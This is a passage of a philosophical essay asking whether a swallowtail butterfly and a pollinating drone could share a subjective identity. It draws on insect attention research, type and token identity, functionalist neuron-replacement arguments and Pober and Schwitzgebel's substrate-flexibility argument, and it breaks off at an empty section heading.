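# Subjective identity across physical substrates: the butterfly and the drone

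## The case and the three questions in it

One problem in the philosophy of mind is whether two systems with different physical substrates could share a subjective identity. A substrate is the physical material and structure that a mind, a state or a process runs in, such as nerve tissue in an animal or silicon chips in a computer. Music has substrates too, and the same album can be stored on vinyl and in a computer file. Much of the difficulty lies in working out what "subjective identity" means.

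The case draws on two debates. The first is about what conscious beings can be made of. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, use "substrate flexibility" for the idea that conscious experience can arise in several kinds of physical medium, not only in the animals that now live on Earth. In the second debate, philosophers of personal identity ask what makes someone the same individual as before, or one individual rather than two.

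A thought experiment brings these debates together. A butterfly and an autonomous drone each pick out the same flower from the leaves and other blossoms, fly to it and land on it. The butterfly does this with neurons and the drone with chips. Could they share a subjective identity despite that difference? Most of the case can come from fact, because biologists have measured what butterflies do at flowers and engineers have built machines that do parts of the same job.

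### At the flower

The Japanese swallowtail, *Papilio xuthus*, is a good choice because biologists know its eyes well. According to *Swallowtail Butterflies Use Multiple Visual Cues to Select Oviposition Sites*, its compound eye has six classes of light receptor: five for ultraviolet, violet, blue, green and red, and a sixth that responds across a broad band. A human eye has three kinds of cone. The swallowtail's receptors also respond to the angle at which light is polarised, which people hardly notice.

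Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analysis on visual and olfactory signals of Papilio xuthus*, compared how strongly colour and smell attract swallowtails. They released ten pairs into a net house with cloth flowers of the same size and shape in seven colours, and moved the flowers round every half hour. When the flowers were unscented, 47% of visits went to blue ones, 27% to purple and 15% to red. Adding honey water to the flowers slightly more than tripled the number of visits. Honey water on stems without the coloured heads drew only nine visits, about one thirty-eighth of the number drawn by colour and honey together. Colour therefore seems to attract the butterflies much more than smell does, though smell adds to its effect.

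Liu and colleagues counted a visit only when a butterfly landed, extended its proboscis (the long feeding tube) and fed. This is a fairly strict measure of behaviour, and it doesn't depend on what the butterfly might feel. Swallowtails went through this sequence even on unscented cloth.

At a real flower, the butterfly also uses touch and taste. *Ultrastructure of the proboscis sensilla of ten species of butterflies* describes bristles at the base of the proboscis that probably register the width and depth of a tubular flower, and peg-shaped sensors that respond to chemicals on contact. The parts of the butterfly's brain have reasonably distinct roles. Signals from the eyes and antennae first reach the optic and antennal lobes. *The diversity of lepidopteran spatial orientation strategies* (Grob, Farnworth and colleagues, 2025) describes two further centres that combine these signals: the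 mushroom bodies, which serve learning and memory, and the central complex, which serves orientation and movement. *Rapid expansion and visual specialisation of learning and memory centres* reports that in *Heliconius* butterflies, the pathways for sight and smell end in largely separate areas of the mushroom bodies. According to Grob and colleagues, a monarch butterfly keeps a straight course by comparing its present heading with a desired heading held in short-term memory.

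Engineers use the same sort of comparison to guide a machine to a flower. A pollinating drone needs a camera, a processor that finds a target in the picture, and a controller that sends the motors commands to reach it. The micro-drone in *Enhancing Greenhouse Pollination with CNN-Based Micro-UAV for Real-Time Flower Detection* (2026) runs a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise visual patterns from example pictures. The network sorts the camera's images into flower and non-flower during flight, and the navigation software steers the drone towards the flowers.

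The last few centimetres need more care. *FloPE* (2025) describes a robot arm, but a drone could use much the same procedure. The arm first searches, taking pictures from different angles until its estimate of a flower's position has little uncertainty. It then moves to a few centimetres short of that position, where the software discards the stored estimate and works from the live picture. The software computes the distance and direction from the arm's tip to the flower, moves the joints to reduce the gap, and repeats until the two line up. The tip then rubs the flower to transfer pollen, and the software records the flower as pollinated and goes back to searching.

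*Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing* (2026) describes a robot that flew past obstacles and landed on a sunflower using only its own sensors. A person directed it with a joystick, so the flight was not autonomous, although in one trial a distance sensor detected the height of the flower and the controller corrected the altitude without a command. The drone in the thought experiment combines all these abilities in one machine. Working pollination drones are clumsier. *A Comprehensive Review of Current Robot-Based Pollinators in Greenhouse Farming* (2024) notes that unstable flight can blur their pictures and that leaves get between them and the second layer of flowers.

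The swallowtail feeds at the flower, while the drone gets nothing from it, and this difference has little to do with neurons or chips.

### What "attending" means

Researchers in animal behaviour can define attention without reference to experience. *The Ecological View of Selective Attention* treats it as selecting a target for response and suppressing responses to distractors. In this sense, saying that the butterfly and the drone both attend to the flower does not imply that either is aware of it. "Attend" can also suggest awareness, but using it that way would assume an answer to a large part of the problem.

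Insects attend in this sense. A fruit fly between two moving bars goes to one of them, and experimenters can sway its choice with a visual cue on one side. *Testing Bottom-up Cuing Effects on Target Detection and Discrimination in Bumblebees* mentions that a flash on a screen can draw praying mantises away from simulated prey. *Preattentive facilitation of target trajectories in a dragonfly visual neuron* describes selection in a single cell. When two small targets move across the dragonfly's view, the neuron responds to one as though the other were absent. If a high-contrast distractor suddenly appears, the neuron sometimes stays with that target and sometimes switches. None of these insects is a butterfly, but a swallowtail that flies to one blue flower among seven colours is also selecting a target.

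The drone also qualifies as attending, because while it homes in, its distance from the chosen flower drives the motors and the other flowers in the picture do not. It does not follow that either the drone or the butterfly experiences anything. Nagel (1974) argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* that one could ascribe functional states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing, so an account of those states cannot be a full analysis of experience. Nagel allowed in a footnote that such robots may be impossible, but added that, if so, nobody could discover it just by analysing the concept of experience.

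### Experience and its subject

The thin definition omits phenomenal consciousness, which means having experience at all. Philosophers still use Nagel's phrase for it. He wrote that a creature is conscious exactly when "there is something that it is like to be that organism". The word "like" is a little misleading, since the phrase makes no comparison. Nagel glossed it as "how it is for the subject himself".

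At seven, an alarm clock registers the time and rings, and a sleeper wakes. There is presumably nothing it is like for the clock to do this, but there is something it is like for the sleeper to hear the noise. A subject is whatever has an experience, and here it is the sleeper.

Nagel chose bats rather than wasps or flounders because, he observed, people gradually lose their faith that there is any experience at all as they move down the tree of life. A butterfly is about as far down as a wasp. That makes this thought experiment harder than Nagel's, because there may be nothing it is like to be the drone, and there may be nothing it is like to be the butterfly either.

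### Three things that "shared" can mean

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "same," which can mean the same type or the same token. *Types and Tokens*, by Liebesman, gives the example of a note to a child that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count types and four if we count tokens, the particular inscriptions on the paper. Mental states can be counted in the same two ways. Pain is one type of state with many tokens, both in one person's life and across different people.

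Philosophers make a closely related distinction between qualitative and numerical identity. Qualitative identity is being exactly alike, as two copies of a book are. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing, as the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. If two neighbours drive "the same car", they may own matching cars (qualitative identity) or share one (numerical identity).

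"Shared subjective identity" can accordingly mean any of the following:

1. Both are subjects. There is something it is like to be the butterfly, and something it is like to be the drone.
2. Both have the same kind of experience. What it is like for the butterfly at the flower is just what it is like for the drone, so that their experiences are two tokens of one type.
3. Both are one subject. The one who has the butterfly's experience is numerically the same as the one who has the drone's.

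Answering yes to an earlier question does not imply a yes to a later one. Suppose one sister has a headache while the other is enjoying the smell of coffee. Both are subjects, but their experiences are nothing alike. An hour later, the second sister gets a headache exactly like her sister's, with the same throb behind the same eye. Their experiences are now of the same kind, but there are still two people in pain, and one may recover before the other.

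If there is nothing it is like to be the drone, the answer to the first question is no, and that settles the other two. The drone would have no experience to compare with the butterfly's, and there would be no subject there to be identical with anyone. But a single subject need not have only one kind of experience. A person with one hand in warm water and the other in cold feels both warmth and cold at once. Even if the butterfly and the drone were somehow a single subject, the flower might look different through the compound eye than through the camera.

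Sharing a point of view, in Nagel's sense, also does not imply being one subject. Such a point of view "is a type", which more than one individual can take up, so a butterfly and a drone that shared one would be alike in the way the two sisters with headaches are alike.

The question of whether the butterfly and the drone are one subject can arise in two situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates how many people there are at a given moment from what it takes for someone to exist at one time and again at another. It warns that these are two settings in which to count, not two kinds of identity. When the butterfly and the drone are side by side at the flower, the question is whether there is one subject or two. If somebody later copied the butterfly's brain into the drone, the question would be whether the butterfly's subject had survived in the machine.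 The entry also distinguishes a more familiar sense of "identity", the traits that a person takes to define who she is, as in "identity crisis". That sense is not relevant to this case.

### Function and material

A thing's functional role is what it does in the system it belongs to, meaning what causes it and what it causes in turn. A rubber wedge, a brick and an old dictionary can all serve as doorstops because each can hold a door open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple theory of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and, unless some stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. On this theory, any creature with a state in that role is in pain, which would include an android with the right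 inorganic states.

The doorstop also illustrates multiple realisability, the thesis that different kinds of physical state can realise one kind of mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* defines the general idea as tokens of two or more distinct types realising the tokens of a single type. Memory is a common example. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people remember using the hippocampus and bees using their mushroom bodies, and one day memory might run on implanted chips. Butterflies also have mushroom bodies, so the example extends to them. The same entry reports that critics doubt how common multiple realisation is, since some supposed examples look weaker on closer study. This doubt matters for a pollinating machine that keeps a record of finished flowers, because the record does one of the jobs of a memory, but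 it is an open question whether that is enough to make it the same kind of state as a bee's memory.

### Who answers which question

*New Paper in Draft* (2026), a blog post on Pober and Schwitzgebel's argument, names two of the main camps, functionalists and biologicists. Functionalists hold that the right high-level organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. Their view bears on whether both visitors are subjects and whether they could have the same kind of experience. Biologicists hold that biological details are crucial, which bears mainly on whether the drone could be a subject at all. Identity theorists equate each type of mental state with a type of neural state, so they seem committed to denying that the two visitors could have the same kind of experience.

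Other philosophers take a subject to be a point of view, meaning a representation of the world organised around a system's own position, body and needs. This view bears on both whether each visitor is a subject and how many subjects there are. Theories of persistence, which explain survival by psychological continuity, physical continuity or some mixture of the two, address whether the butterfly's subject could later be the drone's. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole* that the number of subjects at the flower at any one moment may not be a definite whole number.

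## The view that the same organisation gives the same mind

Functionalists are the most open to the idea that a drone could have the same mind as a butterfly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the most influential argument against equating mental states with brain states had multiple realisability as a premise. Hilary Putnam made that argument about animals in 1967.

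### Pain in an octopus

In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) argued against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. For the theory to be true, mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that can feel pain must all be in the same physical-chemical state when they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in that state. Putnam allowed that evolution might have produced such a state, just as it gave octopuses and mammals eyes with almost the same structure from different kinds of cells. But the theory requires a shared physical state for every mental state, so it fails if, for example, a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry but the physical states behind their hunger differ. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists.

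He proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, and made this precise with an idea from computing, the machine table. A machine table lists a system's possible states. For each combination of state and sensory inputs, it gives the probability of each next state and of each movement. A crude table for a swallowtail might include a hungry state, in which the butterfly is likely to approach a blue patch, and a fed state, in which it is unlikely to. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so a nervous system and a computer could both fit it.

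Putnam suggested that an organism can feel pain only if it has a particular kind of functional organisation. It must have something like an order of preference, learn from experience, and have sensors that normally signal damage to its body or dangerous heat and pressure. The signals from those sensors must rank very low in its preferences. He also excluded organisms with parts that each have this kind of organisation, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single thing in pain.

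Putnam's evidence was that people already use behaviour to classify animals. Nobody would call an animal thirsty unless it tended to seek drink and stop when it had had enough. Similar behaviour in two animals is some reason to expect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to expect similar chemistry.

This was a prediction about what biology would find, and some philosophers now think it was less likely to hold than Putnam supposed. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, recounts Bechtel and Mundale's objection that such arguments rely on coarse descriptions of minds and fine descriptions of brains. If "pain" covers whatever people and octopuses have in common, their brains also have a good deal in common when described just as loosely. A finer description reveals differences between their pains as well as their brains. Putnam's living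 examples also all have nervous systems, so they show at most that several kinds of nerve tissue can support pain, which is far from showing that chips can.

### Lewis's Martian

In his 1980 essay "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", David Lewis imagined a Martian with a state that injury causes and that makes it try to get away from the cause, just as pain does in people. But the Martian has no neurons. Closer To Truth's *Lewis's Analytic Functionalism and Causal Role Identity Theory* describes its insides as hydraulic hardware, and *Mad, Martian, but not mad Martian pain* (2004) adds that cavities in its feet inflate. If pain were simply the activity of certain human nerve fibres, the Martian could not be in pain. Lewis thought a credible theory must allow for Martian pain.

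Lewis also imagined a madman whose pain is caused by exercise and makes him concentrate rather than want it to stop. A simple functionalist has to deny that this man is in pain, because his state has the wrong causes and effects. Lewis's solution was to say that pain, in a given population, is the physical state that normally fills the causal role of pain there. That state is neural in humans and hydraulic in Martians. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that normally fills the role in humans. Oddly, this means that whether a drone was in pain would depend partly on which population it belonged to, and a one-off prototype has no obvious population.

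Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, replied to critics who thought that functionalists forget how pain feels. He denied this. He held that to talk about how pain feels is to talk about pain and its causal role, and that part of this role is to make us judge that we are in pain and recognise it when it returns. If he is right, the Martian's pain hurts. But a critic may think that a hydraulic system could fill the whole role and feel nothing, and the Martian example gives her no reason to change her mind.

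### Replacing neurons one at a time

The neuron-replacement argument is meant to answer that doubt. Its best-known form is in Chalmers (1995), *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" means the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Chalmers credited earlier versions of the argument to several writers, including Pylyshyn (1980) and Cuda (1985), who wrote an article against "neural chauvinism".

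Chalmers wanted to show that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A description of a functional organisation gives the number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules for how each component's next state and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and inputs. Two systems are functional duplicates if they share an organisation described in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do. For a brain, a description at the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough. Duplicates must also be in corresponding states when compared, because a sleeping twin does not share a waking twin's experiences.

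The argument assumes the opposite of what Chalmers believed and tries to derive something incredible from it:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a conscious person could have no experience. Chalmers called this duplicate Robot.
2. A surgeon could turn the person into a copy of Robot by small steps. The surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and gives out the same signals in response. A neighbouring neuron goes next, and the two chips can now communicate digitally. This continues until no neurons remain.
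3. Each chip does what its neuron did, so the organisation stays the same throughout, and the person goes on behaving and talking as before.
4. Experience is present at the start and absent at the end. Either it disappears at a single step, or it fades over many.
5. Neither is plausible, so Robot has experience after all.

If experience disappeared at a single step, swapping one neuron for a chip and back would turn a person's whole field of experience off and on. The neuron could itself be replaced in smaller steps, until swapping only a few molecules had the same effect. Chalmers pointed out that no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.

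To show what is wrong with fading, he described Joe, who is halfway through the series and at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise, though he hears only a distant rumble, and what he calls a "throbbing headache" is a slight twinge. Joe is awake, attentive and perfectly rational, but he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

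Chalmers found this hard to believe because, in every known case, conscious beings who are able to think about their experiences can judge them fairly well, unless they are distracted or irrational. When experience fades in ordinary life, as when someone is falling asleep, other abilities fade with it. Some brain-damaged patients insist that they can see when they are blind. Chalmers answered that something has gone wrong with how these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe's reasoning works as well as anyone's.

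John Searle had imagined the case differently. As chips replace his neurons, the patient realises with horror that he is going blind, then hears his own voice calmly report a red object. He is right about his experience but has lost control of his speech. Chalmers replied that the horror would need a physical basis somewhere in the patient's head. The remaining neurons do exactly what they did before, when they supported no such thought, and the chips do only what the replaced neurons did. The patient could therefore have the new belief only if beliefs did not depend on the brain at all.

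Chalmers did not offer this as a proof. One can accept that Joe is possible, and the argument only shows what else one must then accept. Its conclusion is also limited to the laws of nature, and he allowed that a duplicate without experience involves no contradiction.

### Switching between red and blue

Even if the argument succeeds, a silicon duplicate might have experiences of a different kind, such as seeing blue where the original sees red. Joe's case does not rule this out, because people partway through such a change need not be mistaken about how vivid their experiences are or how many shades they can tell apart. The butterfly and the drone could therefore both be subjects and still experience the flower quite differently.

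Chalmers tried to close the gap with an argument he called dancing qualia. Suppose that a person sees red, a silicon duplicate sees blue, and the replacement is divided into ten stages, each covering a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must change the colour enough for someone to notice. The surgeon builds the silicon circuit for that stage and installs it beside the matching neural circuit, with a switch to put either one in control.

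The person looks at a red apple, and the surgeon flips the switch. If material matters, the apple now looks blue. But the organisation has not changed, so the person does not start, frown or say anything. The surgeon can keep flipping the switch, making the apple look red, then blue, then red again, and the person notices nothing despite paying full attention. Chalmers thought this even harder to accept than the case of Joe. The same argument works against the idea that experience could be missing, because a switch could also take the person from seeing vivid red to experiencing almost nothing.

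Chalmers had the switch replace only a tenth of the brain because, if it replaced half, one could say that it had created a new person, who would naturally notice no change. He acknowledged that the argument cannot exclude a tiny shift between two neighbouring shades of red, or a change at the edge of vision where the person is not attending. The surgeon also could not directly wire in a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the tissue around it, as a chip might. For such cases, Chalmers proposed running the experiment on a slowed-down or speeded-up version of the circuit. This leaves only the possibility that speed alone alters experience, which he thought would be an arbitrary way for nature to work.

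### Zuboff's gadget and the lucky shell

Arnold Zuboff reached a stronger conclusion with a shorter argument. His *What Is a Mind?* describes a surgeon replacing the left half of someone's visual cortex with a gadget of wires and transistors that sends the rest of the brain exactly the impulses the missing tissue would have sent. The person will speak, move and think as before, because the parts of the brain that do those things receive the same signals.

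The left half of the visual cortex handles the right side of the visual field. Suppose that after the surgeon replaced that half, everything on the right looked metallic or was missing. The person would still compare the two sides and sincerely report that they matched. Zuboff found this absurd and concluded that the experience must be the same. It matters that the surgeon replaces only half, because a change on one side would clash with the other side and with every memory of how things used to look. One can perhaps imagine somebody who has seen red as blue since birth and functions normally, because everything in that person's mind fits together.

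Zuboff saw a problem with replacing chunks until none of the brain is left. Suppose the gadget is only a shell with random energy playing over its surface, and by an enormous coincidence it sends the same impulses the visual cortex would have sent. Zuboff thought the person would still see normally. Now suppose a shell like that replaces the whole brain and, by luck alone, the body walks, talks and answers questions just as its owner would have done. Zuboff thought there would be no mind in this case, because nothing inside is remembering, wanting or deciding.

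So a replacement can have all the original's effects on the muscles and still fail to preserve the mind. Once the surgeon reaches the parts of the brain that carry out speech, memory and movement, the new parts have to preserve those functions and the boundaries between them. Zuboff thought that replacing single neurons with tiny gadgets would be a safe way to do this. He held that preserving the functions preserves the experience as a matter of logic, whereas Chalmers claimed only that it does so by a law of nature. But Zuboff also admitted that swapping red and blue throughout someone's mind could still seem possible to him, and he called functionalism the lesser of two apparent absurdities.

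### Whether anyone would notice

Both philosophers rely on the claim that a person would notice a large change in experience. Schwitzgebel (2010) disputed this in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. After the switch, the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals as before. If introspection relies on those signals, it would miss even a real change, and there is nothing absurd about that. Zuboff starts from the same fact and concludes that there was no change to miss. He and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether experience can differ in a way that the rest of the brain cannot register, and the thought experiment alone does not settle this.

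A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post sided with Chalmers because Chalmers never claimed to find a contradiction. That is true, but it makes the argument a comparison of plausibilities, and what people find plausible here depends a good deal on what they already think about silicon.

Schwitzgebel later turned this into an objection about the argument's audience. The argument is meant to persuade people who doubt that Robot is conscious. They give no weight to Robot's sincere insistence that it sees bright red, or they would need no further argument. But Joe's reports come from the same organisation as Robot's, with fewer chips. The doubters should therefore accept that Joe could not be so wrong only if they have a reason to trust him that does not apply to Robot.

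Chalmers distinguishes Joe from Robot on the grounds that Joe is conscious, so there is somebody to be right or wrong, while in Robot, if the doubters are correct, there is nobody. But the people whose reports we have learned to trust all have ordinary brains, and half of Joe's has been replaced. Somebody who believes that chips cannot support experience will expect Joe's reports to become less accurate as the chips go in. Defining introspection as a process that gets experience right does not help, because the doubters will then ask whether Joe is introspecting at all. Schwitzgebel also had reservations about the tepid pink, since experiencing pink seems to be different from experiencing red, rather than a lesser amount of experience.

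Ned Block makes a related complaint that, even if the new hardware made no difference to behaviour, it begs the question to infer that experience could not have changed. Godfrey-Smith (2023) more or less endorses this complaint in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*. These objections seem right about committed doubters. For someone with no settled view about silicon, having to accept massive error in a rational person is still a drawback, so the argument has some force.

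### Whether a perfect duplicate could exist

Godfrey-Smith's own objection comes earlier, at the step where the surgeon installs a chip that does the same thing as a neuron. He denies that any chip would do exactly the same thing. It might respond a millisecond late, or two processes that used to run in step might drift slightly apart. He thinks it is an ill-posed question how accurate the timing must be for a "perfect" duplicate, because functional similarity comes in degrees. As more chips go in, the small differences add up and also appear in the person's behaviour. We then have no reason to believe that experience stays the same, and it may change "first a little, then a lot."

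Cao gives biological reasons to expect differences. A doorstop has one simple job, but a neuron has many at once, and each narrows the range of things that could replace it. Neurons affect one another through diffusing chemicals such as nitric oxide as well as through electrical pulses. Molecules that help supply the cell's energy also serve as signals. Neurons change their own future responses as they work. Cells called glia regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies one type of glial cell directly controls some behaviour, including the startle response. A computer might simulate all this in principle, but Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computation.

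This is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy a butterfly from its connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections, because the map leaves out the diffusing chemicals and the glia.

Chalmers anticipated part of the objection. If glia matter, he wrote, then the surgeon must replace them too. If silicon cannot do what neurons do, there are no silicon duplicates, and his principle is unaffected because it concerns only systems that share an organisation. Cao agrees that her claims are compatible with the principle. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, observes that it could hold even if the laws of nature allowed no conscious systems except those built from neurons, glia and similar materials. The principle may therefore be true without applying to the drone.

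Another reply helps the drone more. Neurons are noisy, so the same neuron in the same situation might respond in any of several ways. In a later book, Chalmers argued that a substitute therefore need only respond within that range. Godfrey-Smith answers that this works for a single operation but not over time. A neuron's activity changes how it will respond later, so small differences compound.

Small differences between the chips and the neurons they replace do add up over time, but so do the effects of noise in a living brain. If the noise had gone differently on Monday, the brain would be in a somewhat different state by Friday, and nobody would infer that it had begun to lose consciousness. For drift to threaten experience, the chips would have to cause a larger or more systematic departure than ordinary noise does. If the differences stay at the scale of milliseconds, Joe is still wrong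 about almost everything he feels, and his case is nearly as hard to believe as before. If they become large, he may start to act and talk differently, and then he is no longer a duplicate. Godfrey-Smith's objection removes the guarantee that experience stays exactly the same, but it does not make a large and unnoticed loss likely. He accepts that the objection does not show that biology matters, and his reasons for thinking that it does come from the study of nervous systems.

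### The copied drone

Suppose engineers build a drone whose control system duplicates the organisation of a swallowtail's nervous system. If there is something it is like for the swallowtail to see the blue flower, then on Chalmers's principle there is something it is like for the drone, and their experiences are of exactly the same kind. The same inference holds from the drone to the butterfly, so either both are subjects or neither is. The principle leaves open which, and it doesn't support the idea that they are one subject. If both have experiences, they have two experiences of the same type, as the sisters with matching headaches did.

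The requirement of corresponding states is hard to meet here because a copied brain would have to receive signals like those from a swallowtail's eyes and proboscis, and an ordinary quadcopter has only a camera and rotors. Grush (2016), in *Some puzzles concerning relations between minds, brains, and bodies*, points out that functionalists disagree about where the important functions are. Some place them in the brain alone, in which case converting the camera's output into the right signals might be enough. Others include the body, or the surroundings as well, and would want the drone to have working equivalents of the wings and proboscis.

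The argument is also harder to apply to a butterfly. Joe's case is hard to believe because he is wrong about his own experience, and Chalmers confined that premise to beings with enough conceptual sophistication to make such judgements. A swallowtail presumably makes none, so if a surgeon replaced its neurons one by one and its experience faded away, it would not be mistaken about that experience. The case for the copied drone therefore has to start from humans. If the material makes no difference to human experience, it would be strange for it to make a difference to a butterfly's. This inference is reasonable but weaker than applying the argument to the butterfly directly.

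Zuboff's version may apply a little more widely, since it covers movement as well as speech. He thinks it absurd that someone could slow down for a red signal without the look of red that prompts it. By the same reasoning, a butterfly that steers by the blue of a flower could not lose the look of blue while its steering stayed the same. But this assumes that the butterfly steers by how the flower looks to it, and it is an open question whether flowers look any way at all to a butterfly.

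### The ordinary drone

The pollinating drone in the thought experiment is not a duplicate of a butterfly, because the states of its software do not correspond to the states of a swallowtail's neurons. The replacement argument therefore implies nothing about the drone. That the drone flies to the same flower is only weak evidence of a mind, since Zuboff's shell moved a whole human body correctly and had no mind. But the drone differs from the shell in that its internal states guide its flight, so a functionalist has to look at what those states do.

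Some of the drone's states do the same job as states of the butterfly, at least on a loose description. Both select one flower and disregard the rest. Cao doubts that anything other than a brain could realise the whole range of a brain's functions, but is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions. Picking out a flower could be one of these capacities. A functionalist can readily agree that both attend to the flower in the thin sense.

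By Putnam's standard, a hungry animal's behaviour aims at food and changes once it has had enough. The swallowtail roughly fits this description. The drone does not, because it takes nothing from the flower and moves on when its software has recorded the flower as finished. It does not meet his conditions for pain either, because it has no sensors for damage to its body and no order of preference in which signals from such sensors would rank near the bottom. Functionalism therefore gives no reason to attribute hunger or pain to the ordinary drone, and this conclusion does not depend on the drone being built from chips. Whether the drone has some other kind of experience depends on which functions are enough for experience, a question Chalmers left unanswered.

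Engineers could make the drone more like the butterfly without copying any neurons. They might put charging points in the flowers and program the drone to seek them out when its battery ran low and to leave when the battery was full. The drone would then have a state that played roughly the role of hunger, and functionalists would have to decide whether a rough match is enough.

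## The view that different materials can have different minds

Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with Cao and Godfrey-Smith that a silicon chip probably could not do everything a neuron does. They still think that consciousness can arise in very different materials, and they argue for this without relying on duplicates. Their argument is about life elsewhere in the universe, and it has three premises:

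1. The universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, counting past and future ones.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.

If all three are true, consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates. The experience in those substrates need not resemble ours, so the objection that perfect duplicates are impossible does not affect the argument. Humanlike experience may well require neurons almost exactly like ours, but some other kind of experience could still arise in something else. Ned Block holds that similarity to humans is the only sufficient ground for attributing consciousness to anything else. Anyone who agrees with him will reject the third premise.

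### Flexibility by degrees

A cup can be glass or ceramic, and a hard drive can be magnetic, optical or solid-state, but nobody could make a cup out of air or a hard drive out of cheese. Pober and Schwitzgebel therefore treat substrate flexibility as a matter of degree. The fewer limits a property places on its possible substrates, the more flexible it is. A property is completely substrate dependent if only one substrate will do, and completely substrate independent if anything will do. Being a hydrogen atom is close to complete dependence, and being a cup is somewhere between the two extremes.

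Flexibility also depends on grain, meaning how finely we describe the property. Corkscrews can be made of many materials, but a "corkscrew of moulded plastic in exactly this shape" can vary very little. Similarly, humanlike consciousness may be much less flexible than consciousness in general.

"Substantially different" here means that two organisms consist of different chemical kinds, such as different inorganic molecules or different small organic building blocks. Even an alien with wet, carbon-based nerve cells would be substantially different from us if its proteins contained unfamiliar amino acids, and a chip is much less like a neuron than that alien's nerve cells are.

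### A thousand species

Astrobiologists usually estimate the number of technological civilisations, because radio signals or enormous structures might reveal them. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume one civilisation per billion galaxies, or about a thousand in the observable universe's roughly one trillion galaxies. They call this extremely conservative because they take the median scientific estimate to be more than one per galaxy. But *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), which they cite for that median, argues that we may be the only intelligent civilisation in the observable universe.

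They also cite Frank (2015), *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, on how often evolution has produced a technological species. By its figures, a thousand such species would require odds of roughly one in four billion billion on each habitable planet. Nobody knows the actual odds, though that threshold sounds easy to exceed.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how much this ignorance matters. In one of its examples, the chance of a civilisation at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If all nine are set to the middle value of 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations and will almost certainly have at least one. If each factor instead varies over its whole range, about 21% of simulated galaxies have no civilisations.

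With more realistic ranges, they put the chance of more than one civilisation per galaxy at 48%, which would satisfy the first premise many times over. But they also put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 38%. This rises to between 39% and 85% after accounting for the fact that nobody has detected any aliens, depending on how easily we should have noticed them. These figures are for civilisations that exist at one time, while the premise covers all that ever exist. The difference probably matters little, because making life ten billion times more likely to start had only a minor effect on their result.

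Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, are more optimistic because they count humanity as evidence. If a theory predicts an average of *n* civilisations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*n*). They exclude theories with *n* below 0.051, for which that chance is less than about 5%. When they apply this limit to their own reconstruction of the earlier model, 97.6% of the remaining possibilities have an expected number above one for the observable universe, and 68% have more than one per galaxy.

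Whether humanity should count as evidence is controversial. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that it should not, because anyone who asks how common civilisations are must already belong to one, however rare they are. Baak and Snoek reply with the example of a coin that has landed heads many times in a row. The tosses are over, but they are still evidence that the coin has two heads.

Carter also made an argument from timing, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues developed. Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make complex life impossible in about another billion. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect it to have appeared much earlier. Its late arrival suggests that some of the necessary steps usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Even with only two such steps, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues'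 model gives a probability of more than 90% that intelligence had less than a 1% chance of appearing in time.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests instead that Earth's surface may have been unsuitable for humans, and for some of the earlier steps, until the environment changed. Once conditions allowed, evolution might have moved fairly predictably. The paper presents this as a testable alternative and does not claim to have refuted Carter.

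Many scientists think intelligent aliens probably exist. Vickers's *Do aliens exist?* reports surveys from 2024 in which 58.2% agreed and only 10.2% of astrobiologists disagreed. But these are opinions, and a single intelligent alien species anywhere would be enough to make them correct. A thousand species is a reasonable guess, but not an extremely conservative one. If there are no others, the rest of the argument fails too, because we have nobody to compare ourselves with.

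### Other chemistries

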